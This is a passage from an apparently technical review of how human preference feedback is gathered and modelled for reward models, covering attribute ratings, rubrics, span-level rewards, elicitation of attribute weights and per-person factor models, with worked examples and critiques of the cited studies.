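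In Safe RLHF, training on single judgments made a model less harmful, but training on separate judgments reduced harm significantly more, as assessed by GPT-4, an AI annotator. *PKU-SafeRLHF* collected both kinds of judgment for the same question-answer pairs and found that training on the separate ones gave significantly better results for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Because the pairs were the same, easier prompts can't explain the difference. But the single judgments were used in ordinary RLHF, and the separate ones in a method that explicitly limits harm. The advantage could therefore come from the limit as much as from the question the annotators answered, although setting that limit requires judging harm separately.

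### Showing attributes to annotators

Developers can also use attributes to guide an overall judgment. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people choose the better of two responses under three conditions, then added the data to the training of a reward model that had averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks without it. The average rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also saw notes on the prompt, and by 3.2 points when they followed a full set of rules for verifying responses.

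A language model wrote the notes, which listed the qualities a user would want, gave guidelines for each pair, and described the type of task and how objective and controversial the question was. The annotators still gave one verdict per pair, so the experiment tested whether a list helps people choose, not whether they should judge each item separately. Each condition used different prompts and responses, and reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had already differed by up to 0.6 points. The notes improved the gain by 0.7 points, barely more than that earlier difference.

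The full rules made a larger difference. They required annotators to use a search engine when a response needed fact-checking, and to have an AI assistant run any code. This difference fits the findings of Hosking and colleagues, whose crowdworkers missed most of the errors even though "factuality" was on their list. Telling annotators to consider accuracy may help much less than making sure they check it.

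But checking takes time. Hosking and colleagues paid people 60 pence to check two responses for errors and 30 pence to rate their overall quality. If the payments reflect the work involved, a developer could get overall ratings of twice as many responses for the same money.

### Rubrics for individual prompts

A fixed list of attributes doesn't suit some prompts, since a birthday poem doesn't need the same qualities as a medical answer. A rubric is a weighted list of requirements for one prompt. For a question about a medicine, it might require the answer to give the right dose, mention the main side effects and say when to see a doctor. HealthBench, a 2025 health benchmark, uses a separate rubric for each conversation.

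*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics as a reward. An AI annotator marks each requirement as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and the rubric score is the weighted average. If the right dose has a weight of 3 and the other two requirements each have a weight of 1, an answer that gives the right dose, partly meets the second requirement and doesn't meet the third scores (3 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.7.

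Weng and colleagues don't rely on this score alone, because judging requirements separately can miss how the parts of a response work together. The AI annotator also gives an overall score, and small programs check exact requirements such as a word limit. The researchers weighted these components equally when they tested the reward. HelpSteer2 similarly supplements its other attributes with an overall judgment of helpfulness.

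The combined reward chose better responses than the AI annotator did without it. On RewardBench v2, a harder successor to RewardBench, one model improved from 66.3 to 78.1 and a newer one from 80.0 to 85.1. The older model's largest gain, 19.4 points, was on following precise instructions, where the programs probably helped a lot. A version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on overall pairwise comparisons scored 84.1 on the same benchmark. On another benchmark, it scored 92.8, compared with 91.1 for the combined reward. The rubrics reached this level without any human preference data, but they didn't clearly outperform a model trained on a very large number of plain comparisons.

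GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can write good ones or would agree with these. Liu and colleagues come closer to human-written rubrics because annotators checked and edited the AI-written notes for the human-labelled data, but they didn't compare edited notes with unedited ones. A fair test would have people write requirements for some prompts, then check whether they predict the choices of people who haven't read the requirements.

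## Asking which features or passages decided the judgment

An annotator can judge two medical answers on accuracy, clarity and tone without revealing which of the three decided the overall choice. A developer can ask the annotator, and the table shows how someone who prefers answer A to answer B might reply.

| Request | Possible reply | What the reply adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the faulty passages. | The sentence in B that gives the dose | The location of the fault |
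| Name the attributes that mattered. | Accuracy | The attribute behind the choice |
| Explain your choice. | "B recommends twice the safe dose." | Details that no list of attributes includes |

The mistakes an annotator marks may not be the reason for their choice. They may mark a real mistake in B but have rejected B because it was too long. People can also mark errors in a single response, without choosing between two.

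### Rewards for individual passages

If a ten-sentence answer gets a single bad score because one sentence gives the wrong dose, training can identify that sentence only by trial and error. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proposes Fine-Grained RLHF, which rewards parts of a response separately.

To test the method, researchers had a model answer questions in several sentences, using passages from Wikipedia. Annotators marked three types of error in the answers, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each type.

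| Error type | Unit that gets a reward | Weight | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 0.3 | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 0.5 | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 0.3 | 85% |

Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers measured agreement on these larger units. Some of that agreement is due to chance. In the training data, about half the sentence parts contained an error of the first type, and 75 percent of responses lacked some information. Two people marking at random at those rates would agree about 50 percent of the time on the first type of error and 63 percent of the time on missing information.

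The first two reward models give +1 to a unit without an error and −1 to a unit with one. Suppose a medical answer has four sentences and the second gives a wrong dose. With a weight of 0.5, the factuality rewards are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so training discourages the second sentence in particular. But the rewards add up to 1.0, the same as for an answer with only two correct sentences, so one extra correct sentence offsets the penalty for a wrong dose, however dangerous the dose is.

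The third reward model uses the Bradley–Terry loss, although nobody compared responses for it. Annotators had also written a corrected version of each response. A program paired other responses to the same question and labeled as preferred the one whose content was closer to that of the corrected version.

Wu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary RLHF, trained on pairwise comparisons from the same group of annotators. On 200 test questions, annotators found fewer errors of the first two types in the answers from Fine-Grained RLHF. They also judged these answers more complete in 19.5 percent of cases and less complete in 9.5 percent, with ties in the rest. When they compared overall quality, Fine-Grained RLHF won 30.5 percent of the time and lost 24.5 percent. That is 61 wins to 49, a difference that chance could easily produce. Training on marked errors reduced those errors, but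 there is little evidence that people liked the answers more overall. However, the overall comparison was pairwise, the same format used to train ordinary RLHF, so even a draw is evidence in favor of the method.

However, the system used for comparison was weak. Its reward model, trained on overall judgments, correctly predicted only 57.2 percent of new comparisons, while the reward model for missing information correctly predicted 70.9 percent of its own pairs. The researchers see this as a sign that overall judgments are more ambiguous. The gap may also exist because a program labelled the pairs for missing information by a fixed rule, which is easier to learn than human judgments.

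Both formats took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. In that time, an annotator either marked and corrected one response or compared all six pairs among four responses. Marking therefore cost about four times as much per response.

A second experiment tested how much location information helps on its own, using an automatic toxicity detector instead of annotators. One copy of GPT-2, an early language model, received a single reward for the toxicity of its whole text. Another received a reward after every sentence for how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. The average of the worst scores fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Both rewards came from the same detector, so the advantage must come from scoring the text sentence by sentence.

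The results also depend on the weights. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became about a quarter shorter and scored lower on factuality and completeness.

### From marked passages to revised responses

Marked passages can also produce new comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read two long responses, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked their reasons on a list, and chose the better response. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the responses, then revised them one disliked passage at a time. Each revision counts as better than the version before it. If an annotator marks a wrong dose and an unfriendly opening, the two revisions produce two pairs, each of which isolates one fault.

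The researchers trained one model on 1,303 such pairs and another on ordinary comparisons, then had people judge the results. The model trained on revisions had an Elo rating of 1,634, and the one trained on comparisons had 1,465. This gap implies that the revision model would win about 73 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 51 to 81 percent. The number of pairs explains little of the gap, because a model trained on a smaller sample of the revisions still reached 1,620.

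The study has no condition in which the language model revised its responses without human marks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from revision itself, which often improves a text even without feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much each step improves a response, or whether every step does. For example, a half-revised answer may be inconsistent in style.

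The researchers report that the full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses, only 9 percent more than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison. But annotators marked about ten passages per pair and ticked about four reasons for each, which is a lot to do in 36 extra seconds. Their explanation is that comparing long responses already requires people to work out what is wrong with them. If so, marking passages replaces some of that deliberation.

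Annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so those who marked different passages may not have disagreed. This is plausible, but it also means an unmarked passage may well be faulty.

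### Learning from what people leave out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, treat what people leave out as evidence. They assume that an item's total score is a weighted sum of scores for its attributes, which they call features. Their method has four steps:

1. The annotator chooses the better of two items.
2. The annotator says which item is better on each attribute.
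3. The annotator describes in words which attributes mattered for the choice.
4. A program swaps the two items' values on the attributes that the annotator didn't mention, and gives each new pair the original label.

The first two steps supply the joint loss:

loss = (1 − β) × overall loss + β × sum of the attribute losses

Each part is a Bradley–Terry loss. The overall loss uses the gap between the items' total scores, and each attribute loss uses the gap between their scores on that attribute. The constant β balances the overall and attribute losses, and 0.5 worked best.

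Suppose a reward model scores two medical answers on accuracy, clarity and tone, giving A (5, 3, 2) and B (3, 4, 5), with weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The annotator prefers A overall and on accuracy, but B on clarity and tone. The overall gap is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.51. The attribute gaps are 2, 1 and 3, all matching the annotator's choices, and their losses of 0.13, 0.31 and 0.05 add up to 0.49. With β = 0.5, the joint loss is 0.50. The attribute losses would be the same for any weights, so only the overall choice and the swaps provide information about the weights.

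The swaps rely on an idea from pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than they literally say. If someone says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, a listener may infer that its weight didn't matter. The choice should then stay the same if the two mushrooms' weights were swapped. The program makes every combination of swaps, so k unmentioned attributes produce up to 2ᵏ − 1 new pairs. Across the original pair and its copies, each unmentioned attribute favours the chosen item as often as the rejected one, so the reward model learns not to rely on it.

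Peng and colleagues inferred only that an unmentioned attribute doesn't matter for the two values being compared. They chose this over the bolder inference that it never matters, whatever its value.

### Mushrooms, flights and a user study

The first experiment used imaginary mushrooms with six attributes, including colour, texture and smell. One, three or all six attributes counted towards the true reward. A program answered every question perfectly, and the researchers measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the best mushrooms.

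The full method needed fewer examples than plain comparisons to learn an accurate reward. Attribute comparisons and swaps each helped on their own, and the advantage was largest when few attributes mattered. The number of swaps would explain the larger advantage, since a choice produces up to 31 new pairs if one attribute matters, seven if three do and none if all six do. But the program always named exactly the attributes that mattered, which guaranteed that the method was correct to infer that unnamed attributes didn't matter.

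The second experiment added descriptions from an earlier project, in which people had written which flights were best according to a given set of weights on eight attributes, such as price, airline and number of stops. One person wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant attributes. Across 20 sets of weights, the full method again learned faster than the method that used only comparisons, even though the descriptions were often messy.

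For the user study, the researchers recruited 36 people and assigned 12 to each of three formats: plain comparisons, comparisons with attribute judgments, and the full method. Everyone answered 30 questions about mushrooms. The full method again produced the most accurate reward models, especially when few attributes mattered.

| Compared with plain comparisons | Attribute judgments only | Full method |
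|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important attributes feels more natural than judging all of them. But their full method asks for both, so it is odd that it seemed easier than judging attributes alone. With only 12 people per format, the groups may have differed by chance, and the study could easily have missed a real increase in effort.

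The researchers gave the participants weights to apply and trained them to calculate the scores, so the participants could see from the weights which attributes mattered. The study shows that people can report known weights in a useful form, but not that they know which attributes drive their own preferences.

### When an unmentioned attribute still matters

People often give only their main reason. Suppose an annotator weights accuracy, clarity and tone at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. They prefer a response that scores (4, 5, 5) on these to one that scores (3, 3, 2), but mention only accuracy. The program then creates three new pairs and labels the first response in each as better.

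| Pair | Total for the first response | Total for the second | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (4, 5, 5) and (3, 3, 2) | 4.4 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Clarity swapped: (4, 3, 5) and (3, 5, 2) | 4.0 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Tone swapped: (4, 5, 2) and (3, 3, 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Both swapped: (4, 3, 2) and (3, 5, 5) | 3.4 | 3.8 | No |

The wrong label implies that the accuracy weight is greater than twice the clarity weight plus three times the tone weight. This requires an accuracy weight above two thirds, but the annotator's is 0.6. A reward model that fits all four pairs will therefore overvalue accuracy.

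The annotator answered honestly. Accuracy has the largest weight, so it is a natural answer to a question about what matters. But it contributed only 0.6 points to the first response's lead of 1.6. Tone contributed just as much, because the responses differed by three points on tone and by only one on accuracy. A short explanation may not show whether the annotator means that accuracy matters most to them in general or that it decided this choice.

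Some swaps leave the preference label correct. Suppose the same annotator prefers medical answer A to answer B because A is more accurate, even though B is clearer and kinder. Swapping clarity and tone gives A those advantages too, so A is still better. But the reward model learns almost nothing from this new pair, because A now wins on every attribute. A swap is informative only if it takes an advantage away from the chosen response, and then the label may be wrong. The information that swaps add therefore comes from the assumption about what it means when an annotator doesn't mention an attribute.

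A developer could test that assumption by asking the annotator to judge one more pair, which the program would build so that the chosen response loses all its unmentioned advantages. If the annotator's judgment is a weighted sum and they still prefer that response, the labels on all the other copies are right. In the example, this question would have exposed the mistake.

Such a pair is hard to build with text. A program can swap the weights of two imaginary mushrooms, but giving one medical answer the tone of another means rewriting it without changing its accuracy, a problem Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The revisions in CH-Wang and colleagues' study are easier to produce because they change what the annotator complained about and are meant to leave the rest unchanged. They also don't require the unmarked passages to be irrelevant.

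### Descriptions in simulated environments

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. A program, not people, generated all the feedback from the true reward and from the behaviour of agents that had already learned the task.

| Type | What the program supplied |
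|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip of up to 50 steps |
| Comparison | The better of two clips |
| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's improved version of a clip |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive comparison | The better of two such groups |

Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally led to the best behaviour, with exceptions such as a swimming robot that learned best from demonstrations. Other types of feedback matched or beat plain comparisons in several environments.

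The researchers then added random errors to the feedback. Reward models trained on descriptions stayed closer to the true reward than those trained on ratings or comparisons, and the robots' behaviour was more stable. Moderate noise sometimes improved behaviour, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between clips.

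These "descriptions" have little in common with the reasons a person might give for a choice. Each gives the average reward for a group of single moments, and a reward model received 10,000 of them. A person would have to recognise each group and know its average, and the researchers accept that such feedback would be hard to collect in practice. The noise was also random, whereas people who explain their choices may leave out the same attribute every time.

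Precise numbers can't fully explain the advantage, because descriptive comparisons also did well, and they record only which group is better. Both types of feedback apply to single moments, while ratings and ordinary comparisons cover whole clips. As with the sentence rewards for toxicity, much of the benefit may come from showing more precisely where the reward comes from.

The study also found that a reward model could match the true reward closely and still train a robot badly. Conversely, a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with a reward that correlated only weakly with the true one. Combining all six types did as well as the best single type in one environment, but no better than average in another.

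### Training on written justifications

Annotators can mention anything in a written explanation, but it isn't obvious how a reward model that outputs a single score could use it. Wang and colleagues had annotators justify their preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference, and trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to read two responses, write a similar justification and end with a verdict. They also trained versions that gave only a closing statement or only the number of the better response. The table shows each version's accuracy on RewardBench.

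| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification and verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Closing statement only | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Number of the better response only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

Writing justifications lowered the overall score by 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can learn why a response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating human explanations. But full justifications did best on hard chat, the category most like the training data, and most of their disadvantage came from maths and programming. The reasons people give for preferring one general answer over another may be of little help in finding an error in a calculation.

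Using only one justification per pair, instead of up to three, lowered the overall score to 86.1 and reduced accuracy on hard chat by more than ten points. The researchers warn that their results come from about 6,600 examples of free-form text, and that a larger or more structured dataset might lead to a different conclusion.

The experiment tests only one use of justifications, in which the model writes its reasons before its verdict, so a mistaken reason can lead it to choose the wrong response. A developer could instead use the human justifications to check facts, find attributes missing from a list or revise the responses. A model that explains its verdicts may also be useful to a person who has to review them, even if it is less accurate. But writing an explanation can take hundreds of times as much computation as producing a score.

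### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

People can give a convincing reason that had no influence on their choice. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. They described differences in the stockings instead.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether something similar happens when people judge text from language models. Fifty people each chose between pairs of responses and then justified their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, this page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants missed the swap in 91 percent of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never noticed one.

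In one case, a participant had chosen a response explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Justifications like this one were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a developer could not use either measure to filter them out.

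Other justifications still described the response the participant had originally chosen, and some were too vague to distinguish between the two responses. So people who missed the swap hadn't always forgotten their reasons. The page also hid the original pair, whereas many annotation tools keep both responses in view. Participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, which suggests that many choices were close or careless. The experiment shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence of a real reason, but it can't show how often people misreport their reasons when nobody deceives them.

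AI annotators have a related problem. Wu told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33 percent of cases. Some of the models that objected seem to have relied on the reasons they had just written. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 1.5 percent of the time when it had given reasons with its choice, and 51.7 percent of the time when it had given only the choice.

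Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct a preference only when someone asks for it. When they do, there may be no earlier reason to report. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose. This would make the criteria more likely to influence the choice, but it could also change the preference, much as checking for errors changed how crowdworkers rated overall quality in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

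A better way to test a stated reason is to change what it refers to. If an annotator says they rejected answer B because of its dose, a developer can correct the dose and ask again. If the annotator still rejects B, the dose did not decide the choice on its own. This takes a second judgment, so it is more practical for a sample of the data than for all of it.

How accurate an annotator's stated reasons need to be depends on how they are used. A marked factual error is worth correcting even if the annotator rejected the response for its tone. In Fine-Grained RLHF, annotators mark errors rather than explain their choices, so they need to read carefully but don't need insight into their own motives. Swapping attributes the annotator didn't mention requires much more, because the stated reason has to be both true and complete.

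## Finding the weights people give to different attributes

If an annotator rejects medical answer B because it gives the wrong dose, we know that accuracy decided the choice, but not how much extra clarity would have made up for the error. We can't learn this from attribute scores either, because people who agree that answer A scores 5 for accuracy, 3 for clarity and 2 for tone, and that B scores 3, 4 and 5, can still choose differently. To predict their choices between new answers, a developer also needs to know how much weight each person gives to each attribute.

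### Weights and ranges

A weight describes how much an improvement in an attribute is worth, so it depends on where the improvement starts and ends. "Accuracy matters three times as much as tone" has no definite meaning on its own, because the improvement in accuracy could be from a lethal dose to a correct one, or from a date that is a day off to the correct date.

Swing weighting, a method from decision analysis, states the range in the question:

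1. The annotator imagines an answer that scores 1 out of 5 on every attribute.
2. They pick the one attribute they would most like to raise from 1 to 5. Suppose they pick accuracy. This improvement, or swing, gets 100 points.
3. They say how much the same swing in each other attribute is worth by comparison. Suppose they say 33 for clarity and 33 for tone.
4. The developer divides each number by the total of 166, which gives weights of about 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20.

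With these weights, A scores 4.0 and B scores 3.6, so the annotator should choose A.

Suppose the developer asks only about the ranges that A and B cover, which are 3 to 5 for accuracy, 3 to 4 for clarity and 2 to 5 for tone. If every point on a scale is worth the same, the swings shrink to 50, about 8 and about 25, and the weights become 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The annotator's preferences haven't changed, but tone now has three times the weight of clarity. Applying these weights to scores on the original 1-to-5 scale would cause mistakes. For example, the annotator would prefer (3, 5, 2) to (3, 2, 4), which score 3.2 and 3.0 with the original weights, but with the new weights they score 2.9 and 3.2.

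### Asking how important each attribute is

Most surveys use a simpler question that leaves out the range. In PRISM, for example, participants rated how important it was that a language model "produces factual and informative responses", without knowing how inaccurate the alternative would be. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports average importance ratings of 89.6 out of 100 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 86.8 for fluency. The lowest of the seven averages was 54.2, for reflecting the participant's values. Dividing each average by the total of all seven would give every attribute a weight between 0.10 and 0.16. Fluency would then matter almost as much as factuality, which most people would probably not accept if they had to give up one for the other.

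Another option is to ask people which of two attributes is more important. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) does this with a language model instead of people. The model compares every pair of requirements for a prompt, and each answer counts as a fixed ratio between the two weights. The weights are then calculated as the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, which is a standard method. The sizes of the weights depend on the ratio the researchers chose, because the model's answers determine only their order. For example, if the order is accuracy, clarity, tone, a ratio of 2 gives weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and a ratio of 3 gives 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14.

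### Conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis, which comes from market research, infers weights from choices. The researcher describes each option as a profile, such as "accuracy 5, clarity 3, tone 2", and varies the attributes independently of one another. People choose between profiles, and the researcher fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the scores depend on the attributes:

log odds of choosing A = b₁ × accuracy difference + b₂ × clarity difference + b₃ × tone difference

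If the fitted values of b₁, b₂ and b₃ are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Someone with the same priorities who chooses less consistently might have fitted values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which give the same weights. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses the ratio of two such values to find how a language model weighs two outcomes when it chooses between simulated ways of running a hospital emergency department. The formula includes a term for the order of the options because order affects language models' choices.

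| Method | Question to the annotator | Does it state the range? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How important is accuracy, from 0 to 100? | No | Ratings bunch near the top |
| Swing weighting | If raising accuracy from 1 to 5 is worth 100, what is raising clarity from 1 to 5 worth? | Yes | People may not take the range into account |
| Conjoint analysis | Which of these two profiles is better? | Yes, through the levels in the profiles | Weights for one person require many choices |

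Swing weighting and conjoint analysis may give different weights even if people answer both carefully. In swing weighting, people name an equivalent value, which resembles matching, so the prominence effect could make the most important attribute's weight smaller than in conjoint analysis. Profiles also differ from real answers because people see an accuracy of 3 in a profile, whereas they have to notice the wrong dose when reading answer B.

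### Do stated weights match inferred ones?

Chen and colleagues report that studies of human judgment since the 1970s have found that the weights people report only partly match those inferred from their judgments. To see whether this also holds when people judge language model responses, they analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 PRISM participants had rated from 1 to 100. Each participant had rated up to four responses to the same prompt, so the researchers could estimate which features raised a rating within that set. They then tested whether people who prioritised an attribute more highly in the survey also rewarded it more in their ratings.

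The result depended on how the researchers measured the attribute. A positive figure in the table means that stated priorities and ratings agreed.

| Measure of the attribute | Average agreement | p |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature chosen to match it | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| A mix of 12 text features, fitted to people's impressions | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 | < 0.001 |

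The first row is weak evidence of whether people know their own priorities, because most of the text features were poor measures. For "factual and informative", the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words, but this count was almost unrelated to how factual people found a response. The third row is more encouraging, because people who gave factuality a high priority tended to favour models that others found factual. The agreement disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with impressions of a different attribute, so it doesn't just reflect a general preference for good models. But the researchers added this comparison after writing their analysis plan, and an impression of factuality may be wrong, as Hosking and colleagues' experiments showed.

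The survey also left out some of the features that mattered most. It didn't ask about length, for example, but responses one standard deviation longer than average received 5.6 more points, other things being equal. Participants did mention length in their own words, and those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave it less weight in later ones.

These inferred weights also depend on how much each attribute varies, because they measure the effect of a change of one standard deviation. Someone who cares a great deal about safety would show almost no weight on it if every response they saw was safe. A mismatch between stated and inferred weights therefore doesn't prove that people lack self-knowledge. The inferred weights also may not be the right ones to train on. If people reward length because long answers look well informed, they might prefer a model that follows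 their stated priorities.

### Learning trade-offs with fewer questions

A developer can save effort by choosing each question based on earlier answers. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compares several question formats for this approach. Its program estimates how much a person values each combination of attributes, and how uncertain each estimate is, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that doesn't assume a person's preferences are a weighted sum of the attributes. The program then presents the option with the best prospect of beating the current favourite.

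In the pairwise format, the person compares the new option with the current favourite. In the ranking format, they insert it into an ordered list of all the options so far. In the grouping format, they pick a best option and sort the rest into groups. In the last format, they rank only the top few.

The researchers first simulated people with five attributes. Over 100 runs, all the other formats led to better options than pairwise comparison did, and in fewer questions. Ranking generally did best. The gap was larger when the simulated people made larger errors, but the simulation probably exaggerates it. In every round, the program drew new random errors for all the options in a ranking, as if the person had reconsidered the whole list without any effort. The pairwise format also compared each new option only with the favourite, which gave the program little information about how the losing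 options compared with one another. A different choice of pairs could have reduced this problem.

Fifty people on Mechanical Turk then chose between job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. They had one minute for each of three question formats. In that time they answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking or grouping questions, and all three formats led to similarly good jobs. Participants liked ranking best and grouping least, although they most often felt that the program understood them when they compared pairs. They were playing a character whose preferences the researchers had described, so the study tested how well people can express trade-offs without having to work them out first.

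In a third test, two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam looked for the best of 75 traffic-control settings, which differed on 11 measures of delays and queues. They answered 20 and 22 pairwise questions before they were satisfied, compared with 12 and 8 ranking questions. They chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when comparing pairs, though two people are too few to show that ranking gives more consistent results. Both preferred ranking.

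In the simulations, the program found good options sooner when it began by assuming a weighted sum with equal weights on all attributes. If it kept this assumption, it eventually did worse than a program that had started with none. Dropping the assumption after five questions avoided this problem.

### Letting people correct inferred weights

People can also check and correct the weights that a program infers from their choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named attributes, such as "emotional depth" for films. They matched each attribute to a direction in another model's numerical representations of the options. After each choice, the program describes in words what the choice seems to imply. For example, if someone picks *The Color Purple*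 over *Meet the Spartans*, it might suggest that they love emotional depth. The person can change this to "indifferent" if they chose the film for another reason.

In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. Some only made choices, some could also keep or remove each inference, and some could also adjust it on a five-level scale. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each step changed the accuracy of predicting a person's other choices.

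| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named attributes instead of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Letting people keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Letting people adjust inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named attributes helped more than the edits. The program also had only 10 weights to find when it used random directions, so the gain from the named attributes came from which directions it used. Edits helped most when there were only a few choices, and less as the number of choices grew.

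In both experiments, people preferred descriptions of their preferences that included their edits. For films, this was true even when keeping or removing inferences had not improved the predictions. This could mean that people approve of flattering or plausible descriptions, much as Wu's participants defended choices they hadn't made. But the test counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the person's other choices. Someone who often picks action films but wishes they didn't may correct the program for good reason and still make its predictions worse.

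Wojtowicz and colleagues also found 15 attributes for language-model responses, including conciseness, structure and depth, but nobody edited them. These attributes captured only 6 percent of the variation between responses, compared with 15 to 17 percent in the other areas, so the method may work less well for text.

### The case for comparisons alone

Extra questions would be unnecessary if a model could discover both the attributes and the weights from pairwise comparisons. The reward models described so far mostly fail to do this because they give each response one score for everybody. A factor model instead gives each response several hidden scores and each person their own weights:

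reward for person h = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + w_d × f_d

The hidden scores f₁ to f_d are the same for everyone, but each person h has their own weights. If some people consistently choose accurate answers and others choose kind ones, the model can fit both groups with one score for accuracy and one for kindness. Nobody has to name these qualities, which helps when people can't explain their choices.

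Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn the hidden scores from many people's comparisons, then keep those scores fixed and fit only the weights for a new person. The dataset must record which comparisons came from the same person. They prove that with a fixed number of people, some error remains however many comparisons each person makes, so recruiting more people is better than asking the same people more questions.

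The method was tested on simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 text features, such as length and the number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new person, it predicted that person's other choices about 70 percent of the time. Two large language models that saw the same ten examples did no better than chance. Fitting new weights to an ordinary reward model's features didn't help either, which suggests the features have to come from data that distinguishes between people.

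But the simulated preferences were weighted sums, as the method assumes. A more realistic test used existing reward models in place of people, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Neither test included human participants. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of real PRISM participants, the best use of personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared preferences improved them by 1.11. Participants had a median of only six conversations, so longer histories might help more.

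If a dataset doesn't record who made each comparison, even unlimited pairwise data can hide important differences in people's preferences. Suppose answer A is accurate but cold, answer C is kind but inaccurate, and answer B lies between them. In one population, all six rankings are equally common. In another, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In both populations, every pairwise comparison splits 50 to 50. If we instead ask people to pick the best of the three, each answer gets a third of the votes in the first population, but B gets none in the second.

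*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for normally distributed values. Pooled pairwise choices can't show which preferences tend to go together, but choices of the best of three can. On real data, the benefit was small. For one set of sushi rankings, a model trained on best-of-three choices got 68 percent of predictions right, compared with 66 percent for a standard model that ignores these connections. On most of the film data, the two models did about equally well.

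Hidden scores also can't recover differences that annotators overlook, because a larger model still can't separate how much people value an attribute from how much attention they pay to it. Xing found the same ambiguity in plain comparisons.

### Decomposing comparisons into principal components

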